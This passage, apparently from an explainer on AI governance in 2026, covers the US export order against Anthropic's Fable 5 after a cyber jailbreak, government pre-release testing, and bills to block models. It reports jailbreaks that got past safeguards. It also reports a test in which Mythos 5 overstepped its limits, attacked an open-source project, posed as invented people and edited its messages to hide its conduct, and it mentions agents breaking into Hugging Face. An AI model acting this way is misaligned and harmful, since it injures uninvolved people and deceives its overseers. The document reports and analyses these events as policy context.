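Officials already had doubts about Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

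Accounts of June 12 differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

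Lutnick's letter, quoted by Bloomberg (2026), required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. But he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic had to work out from conversations that officials were worried about a jailbreak.

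The order applied only to foreigners, but under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. So Anthropic would also have had to exclude foreigners living in America, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Older Claude models stayed available.

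The order also covered Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards that Amazon had bypassed in Fable. The risk of foreign intelligence services obtaining Mythos 5 depended on which organisations had access and how well they controlled it. The order therefore seems to reflect the dispute over Anthropic's partner list as well as the jailbreak.

### Anthropic's defence and the government's reply

Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same material and published the results on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

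Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained, and that every AI model needs to be able to help defenders in this way. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

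Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is less convincing for the exploit than for the flaws. Defenders do write demonstrations to confirm that a bug is real. But after Fable's return, Anthropic published categories that list writing exploits as a high-risk use its classifiers should block, and it specifically wrote that it blocks automatic exploit generation. By Anthropic's own standard, Fable shouldn't have produced the exploit, even if it was of little use to an attacker.

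Officials were more concerned with what else a jailbreak might unlock than with these particular flaws. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none was more capable than Mythos. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same bugs doesn't matter, because a better jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would give an attacker much less than a better jailbreak of Fable would.

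That is a sensible reason to worry about Fable, but it isn't evidence that anyone had reached its most dangerous abilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities, but neither Moussouris's reading of the report nor Anthropic's tests support this. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that gave any help specific to a Mythos-class model.

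The company also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers, since none of them can prevent every jailbreak. This follows if the government applies the standard to every model, but the official who spoke to Axios described a narrower policy, under which models at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration first. That policy could still cover the next leading model from each lab, and before the end of June the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

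Anthropic's critics focused on how it acted that day. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration reluctantly imposed the controls because Amodei had refused to act, according to Fortune (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. Security expert Bruce Schneier, who had no stake in the dispute, also observed that users had got around the restriction within days (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*).

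Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Anthropic then had 90 minutes to respond to a threat that, by its account, nobody would describe. If that account is right, its refusal to pause voluntarily is easier to understand, though a pause of a few days might well have harmed the company less than 19 days without Fable.

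### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export controls were designed for goods, designs and source code. The legal dispute was over whether someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department's export control bureau stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not, on its own, a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

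Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because a foreign lab can use distillation to copy many of the model's abilities from its answers. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulation excludes finished programs from its definition of a deemed export. The essay also calls it odd that Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries to restrict almost every foreigner in the world.

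Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so Anthropic could offer its models again, but no court had ruled on whether the government had the power to restrict them.

Members of Congress questioned the process in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that CAISI was responsible for assessing models and that the letter had not needed review by other departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

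Few of the critics denied that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic supports such a power if a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, suggested in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that a government willing to block a model for its hacking abilities might also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. European lawmakers concluded from what they called Washington's "kill switch" that Europe needed its own AI systems.

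### Partial approval on June 26 and full return on July 1

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that first weekend. By June 16 the talks had reached an impasse, but two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal that would include a way to judge how serious future jailbreaks were.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 remained restricted. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he determined that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

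The government therefore restored the version with fewer safeguards first. That sequence makes sense if the main concern was who had the model, because officials could check a short list of defenders but not the general public. It also gave the Commerce Department a direct say over Anthropic's choice of customers, which the White House had lacked when it objected to the Glasswing expansion in April.

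Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives the terms from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep these commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 was available again to some American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

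To restore access to Fable, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and the company says the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how well Fable would resist a new technique. Experts told Herrera and Nolan that no lab knows how to build safeguards that nobody can bypass. Officials had reportedly demanded such safeguards, but the government eventually accepted much less.

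Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reported that users soon complained of many blocked software tasks. Anthropic's own list of benign uses includes debugging. If the finding was as minor as the company maintained, those users lost some of Fable's help for very little added security.

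Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a striking verdict on the old safeguards, because CAISI is part of Commerce, which had shut Fable down while they were in place. But the verdict comes from Anthropic's summary. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders have no CAISI report to compare with the summary.

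On August 7, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced an update to reduce false positives, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms would now usually get an answer from Fable. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for cyber requests because the model was better at hacking, but said its classifiers made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch.

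### What Anthropic promised the government

Alongside the return, Anthropic made four commitments, which go further than the terms reported from Lutnick's letter.

Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Before a broad release, the testers could attack both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working beside them. If this works, officials should learn about a weakness such as Amazon's before the public has the model.

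Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It promised to share its reports on malicious users with the government before publishing them and to join the government software-flaw clearinghouse created by the June 2 executive order.

It offered dedicated teams and a "significant" but unspecified amount of computing power for joint research. It also said it would work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

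Some of Anthropic's promises extended work it had been doing with the government for almost two years. They contain no deadlines and don't bind the government to anything in return. Officials did not agree to give notice before another order or to say what finding would justify one. Anthropic called for regulation that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

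When Anthropic and the government argued in June, they had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores each jailbreak on four measures, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
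| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The total sets the minimum level, so reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it if they think the total understates the danger. They might raise it if a narrow technique had uncovered a severe new flaw in widely used software, or if developers had no quick way to block it. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak behind an ongoing attack on power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms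 the severity.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell would have rated as severe before anyone else knew of the flaw, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

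By this measure, Amazon's finding would probably rate at or near the bottom, since Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all matched it in Anthropic's tests. Others have reason to examine the scale closely, because Anthropic wrote the draft and the scale would have supported the company's side of the June dispute. Anthropic also ran the June tests on the weaker models used for comparison.

Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools is still a reasonable way to decide which to fix first. But the baseline changes as other tools are released, as it does in the labs' arguments about marginal risk. A jailbreak could drop from severe to informational solely because a competitor had released something equally dangerous, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with it as before.

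## June to December 2026: governments test, approve and delay releases

The directive that took Fable 5 offline on June 12 was legally binding. Most other steps that American labs took with the US government in 2026 were officially voluntary, including delaying the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by about two weeks.

### What the law requires

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring labs to get permission before releasing a model, though two laws impose other duties.

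California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and explaining how far outside evaluators took part. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to hold back a model. A developer could publish an alarming report and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed that.

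The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model around the time they put it on the market. The code expects outside evaluators to have appropriate access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

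Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from AI companies, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. No EU body approves models before release, so the Commission would most likely withdraw a dangerous model only after people had started using it. It can't stop a launch outside Europe.

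| Step before or at release | Must an American lab do it? | Can the government use it to stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and a report on the model (SB 53) | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Yes, to sell a covered model in the EU | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model in the EU |
| Give the US government early access (order of June 2) | No | No |
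| Let CAISI or UK AISI test the model | No | No |
| Get an export licence | Only if the Commerce Department demands one | Yes, as Anthropic found in June, though no court has ruled on that use |

### The order of June 2

President Trump signed his executive order on AI and cybersecurity two weeks after postponing it over concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

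A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports usually described them as a period before public release. If a lab gave the government all 30 days and then gave its partners two weeks of early access, the public would wait more than six weeks, and even the defenders chosen as partners would wait 30 days.

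The review covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although biological risks had prompted the labs' most cautious decisions in 2025.

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so officials can't cite that section as authority to block a model. They keep any powers they have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

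Another part of the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws. Several companies can scan the same program and each report the same bug to its maintainer, as the flood of reports from Project Glasswing had shown. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury Department houses the clearinghouse, which is called Gold Eagle. It had already begun taking in flaws by its public launch in July, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

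Gold Eagle could spare maintainers many duplicate reports. It does less to relieve the shortage of people to write fixes, which had held Glasswing back. The only grants mentioned in the order are for using AI to find flaws. A central list of unfixed flaws would also be very useful to spies. The NSA, which breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, helped set up the clearinghouse. The order contains no rule on whether the agency may exploit a reported flaw before anyone fixes it.

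### GPT-5.6 and its twenty approved customers

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before officials had finished the framework. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that only a short list of partners would get the model at first, because the government had asked for this. The request came from two White House offices, the science policy office and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

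Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. Sol found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and developed building blocks for exploits, but it did not build a complete attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

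Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners, some of whom would reach the model through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI did not name them, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. White House officials were approving the model's first customers two months after one of OpenAI's cyber researchers had said that nobody should be picking winners in cybersecurity.

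In the June 26 post announcing the preview, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. A person familiar with the company's thinking said OpenAI was unhappy but expected the arrangement to be temporary, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

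CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the government had approved the release (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The source did not say what the extra tests found, so outsiders can't tell from this account whether the wait made the model safer.

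A White House official denied that there had been any green light, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That accurately describes the June 2 order. But twelve days before Altman spoke to his staff, the same government had threatened OpenAI's main rival with criminal penalties and forced two of its models off the market, so few companies would have treated the next request as optional. The denial also makes the process harder to challenge, because a company or an excluded customer can't appeal a decision that officials say they never made.

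### A framework kept private

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it. An official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that a document didn't have to be broadcast to everyone just because it was unclassified. The framework sets out how officials must protect a lab's model and which partners get early access to it. The order makes the hacking test and the threshold secret, but not the framework.

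*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to Washington on August 4 to review the draft framework, but a source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. A small lab may therefore have to guess whether its next model needs a review.

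Officials have decent reasons to keep the test itself secret. Published hacking tasks could end up in a model's training data, and they would show other governments which abilities worry American intelligence most. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, or to what a lab can do if it disagrees with a finding.

The review also applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Meta and Nvidia, which were developing open models, would not have to submit those for review. This gets the risk backwards in one respect, because published weights can't be recalled, so testing an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before release. Opponents would likely argue that reviewing American open models would only help Chinese companies, which publish theirs without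 any American review, but that depends on how far behind the Chinese models are when the American one comes out.

The government also continued to influence which customers got access after the GPT-5.6 preview. CNBC reported that officials now had to approve, through Gold Eagle, the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House again called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

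### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has testing agreements with five labs. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

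Labs frequently give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, like the versions they use in their own capability tests. Staff from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings, so testers may be able to use secret information that lab staff can't see.

The announcement sets no minimum testing time. The June order sets a maximum of 30 days, and a lab can offer fewer. The Next Web reported that the agreements are not contracts, that a company can withdraw at any time, and that no regulation lets CAISI delay or block a model.

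Even without that power, testers can make a product safer by finding faults that the company can fix. In 2025 CAISI discovered two new flaws in ChatGPT agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. When CAISI combined those flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It is much less clear what CAISI could do if a lab disputed its findings or found them too expensive to act on.

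In the autumn, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that an executive order of September 29 had told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. NIST's page on the centre lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it tests for, so its work extends beyond the order of June 2. CAISSI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help the United States dominate international standards. Those duties might make it reluctant to publish a finding that gave a foreign regulator grounds to act against an American model.

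### Britain's testers have to wait

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. UK AISI had typically tested models before their public release. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

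American officials gave nationality and security as their reasons. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also reported the remark. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

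The second reason would make sense as an argument against a wide release to foreign companies, any of which might leak the model or use it to look for flaws in American networks. It is a weaker reason to exclude a small team of testers in an allied government. By the time the request became public, any British customer could already buy the models. UK AISI stood to lose access before release and the chance to test the models without safeguards.

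The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the labs did not object. It added that Anthropic had limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. Neither company answered Kelly's questions before he published. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself and would again let American developers give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

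The institute's own tests that month showed why a second tester is useful, because OpenAI's tests alone gave too favourable a picture of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reported that, in its simulations of the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. On September 28 AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both results can be true, because the tests put the model in different situations.

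### When the test does the damage

Testing a model with its safeguards off is also dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how a routine cyber test in July 2026 led to attacks on people who were not involved in the test.

To compare two simulated networks, the institute had seven models try to break into them, over 122 runs in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models access to the open internet, so that they had the same resources as a human attacker. In ten runs, an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

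In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. In another incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

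This went on from July 25 to July 28. The institute noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an attentive person had prevented it.

The institute's mistakes contributed to the model's behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the model believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the limits. Nobody had told it not to use the internet against real people, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the right instructions. The institute could not establish when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world. For a follow-up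 published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

UK AISI now allows internet access only when staff can justify it, and is adding monitors that can block an action during a test. These changes are sensible but make the tests a little less like a real attack, and that realism was the reason for open access. CAISI faces the same trade-off whenever a lab gives it a model without safeguards. CAISI has since published its own advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

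The incident also suggests that release may not be the most dangerous moment. Mythos 5 attacked the project from a government research system, and agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. A review in the last 30 days before release would come too late to prevent accidents like these, and the model could cause another during the review itself.

### The White House Accord

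On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making voluntary commitments about how they manage themselves. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

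The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. That gap is short, and a new auditor needs time to learn how a lab works. A larger problem is that each company hires its own auditor, so an AI lab under a voluntary accord could choose a lenient one. Banks and manufacturers also pay the firms that check their accounts, but the law sets much of what those firms must examine and allows them to be punished for a false report.

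The accord still covers some things that the June order doesn't. Auditors could look at how a lab monitors its internal models, while the order covers only the weeks before release. Meta and Nvidia have also signed the accord, although the government's review leaves out their open models. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

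By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would replace requests with law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Safety advocates criticised it as weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

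| Proposal | How the government could stop a release | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised) | It could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | A regulator and evaluations, as in the other two |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | It could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the labs, and liability for unintended harm by models to third parties |
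| Anthropic's draft | It would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent | No licences for evaluators, and some state laws overridden, in wording Anthropic promised to rewrite |

The proposals differ most in whether a model can be released when the evidence of danger is unclear, as it usually is for frontier models. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, though it had no proof. If the developer needs approval, as under Schiff's bill, a regulator can hold the model back while such doubt remains. Anthropic's draft would require much stronger evidence to stop a release than the company acted on with Opus 4. A judge would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, and the same doubt would almost certainly not be enough, so the release would go ahead.

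Requiring a court's agreement has an advantage too, because a judge would make officials explain the danger, which Anthropic says they refused to do on June 12. A law could keep that protection but lower the standard of proof, for instance by letting the regulator impose a short delay on reasonable suspicion and requiring a court to approve any longer one.

None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. A narrower proposal from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish by statute a testing body within NIST called the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The statute would make the body harder for a later administration to close.

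### What a government check is worth, and what it costs

The strongest reason for a government check is that the people a dangerous model might harm have no say in whether the lab releases it. A hospital that loses its records to ransomware gets nothing from the sale of the model used to write the attack. Requiring every lab to wait for the same tests would also weaken the labs' usual excuse, that a company that pauses alone only lets a careless rival take the lead. The 2026 arrangements only partly achieve this, because they are voluntary and leave out open models and foreign developers.

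Secrecy makes the charge of favouritism hard to settle. OpenAI received a request and put its model on general sale 13 days after the preview began. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, received a binding order, and Fable was unavailable for 19 days. Officials could point to a real difference in the companies' conduct. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, whereas the administration accused Anthropic of refusing to act on a warning. Favouritism and the difference in conduct are both consistent with the facts. A published threshold procedure, with reasons for each decision, would let outsiders work out which explanation is right and would protect officials from the charge if it is false.

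Delaying a release shortens the time in which defenders have better models than attackers, by an amount that can be roughly measured. In 2026 UK AISI found that the best open models, which attackers can use freely, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed model spends 30 extra days with the government and open models are still released on schedule, defenders lose between a seventh and a quarter of their lead. The delay may still be worthwhile if testers find a serious hole in the safeguards. The loss would also be smaller if open developers learn partly by copying the answers of released models, since the delay would then slow them down as well. The June order gives hospitals, banks and software makers access after the government, but giving them the model on the first day of the review would avoid most of the loss.

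Allies object mainly to depending on Washington for access. Britain had spent almost three years building an institute that the labs relied on, yet it lost early access to new models because of a request from one White House office. It reportedly regained that access in less than three weeks. A power company in Kenya or Brazil that wants to join Glasswing has no testing institute to offer in return, and if CNBC's sources are right, it now needs approval from Washington as well as from Anthropic.

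## September to December 2026: labs hold back finished models

In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. By November Anthropic was holding back finished models voluntarily. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers meant to stop misuse weren't good enough for them. Anthropic had also postponed training its next model. The company had gone public eleven days before Amodei's disclosure, so its shareholders now had an interest in such decisions too.

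### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei (2026) made the disclosure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on AI regulation. He described the company's delays as first steps towards rules he wanted Congress to impose on every frontier developer.

| What Anthropic held back | Its reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were below the standard it thinks more capable models require | Until the classifiers improve |
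| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls | No dates given |
| Pretraining of its next model | It wanted better security for the weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Use of each model that "advances the frontier" in research on later models | It wanted to try out a speed limit on AI that improves AI | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

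Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers and users intend.

Some news reports confused these delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to the release of a finished model. But the passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) applies them to pretraining. So in January Anthropic will decide whether it has made enough progress on safety to begin training its next model, and it may wait longer. The finished models have no launch date and could come out before January or long after it.

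The delays also address different dangers. Anthropic paused general release because customers might misuse a model to attack someone. It limited its own staff's use of one model, apparently mainly because it feared what the model itself might do, since better monitoring and controls are the usual protection against an agent that exceeds its instructions. Amodei described that limit in the past tense, so it may already have ended.

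The pretraining delay covers both theft and misalignment. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's refusals and misuse it, while a badly aligned model could cause harm without anyone misusing it. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay and that Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no score for the classifiers and doesn't define the standard they failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with overly broad classifiers instead of waiting for better ones. That approach becomes less attractive as models improve, because each harmful request that gets through can do more damage.

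### A summer of escaped tests

Anthropic was cautious because of the summer's accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 had attacked an open-source project during a British government test. According to Johnson, models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their internal test environments that summer, and some hacked real systems while pursuing a goal.

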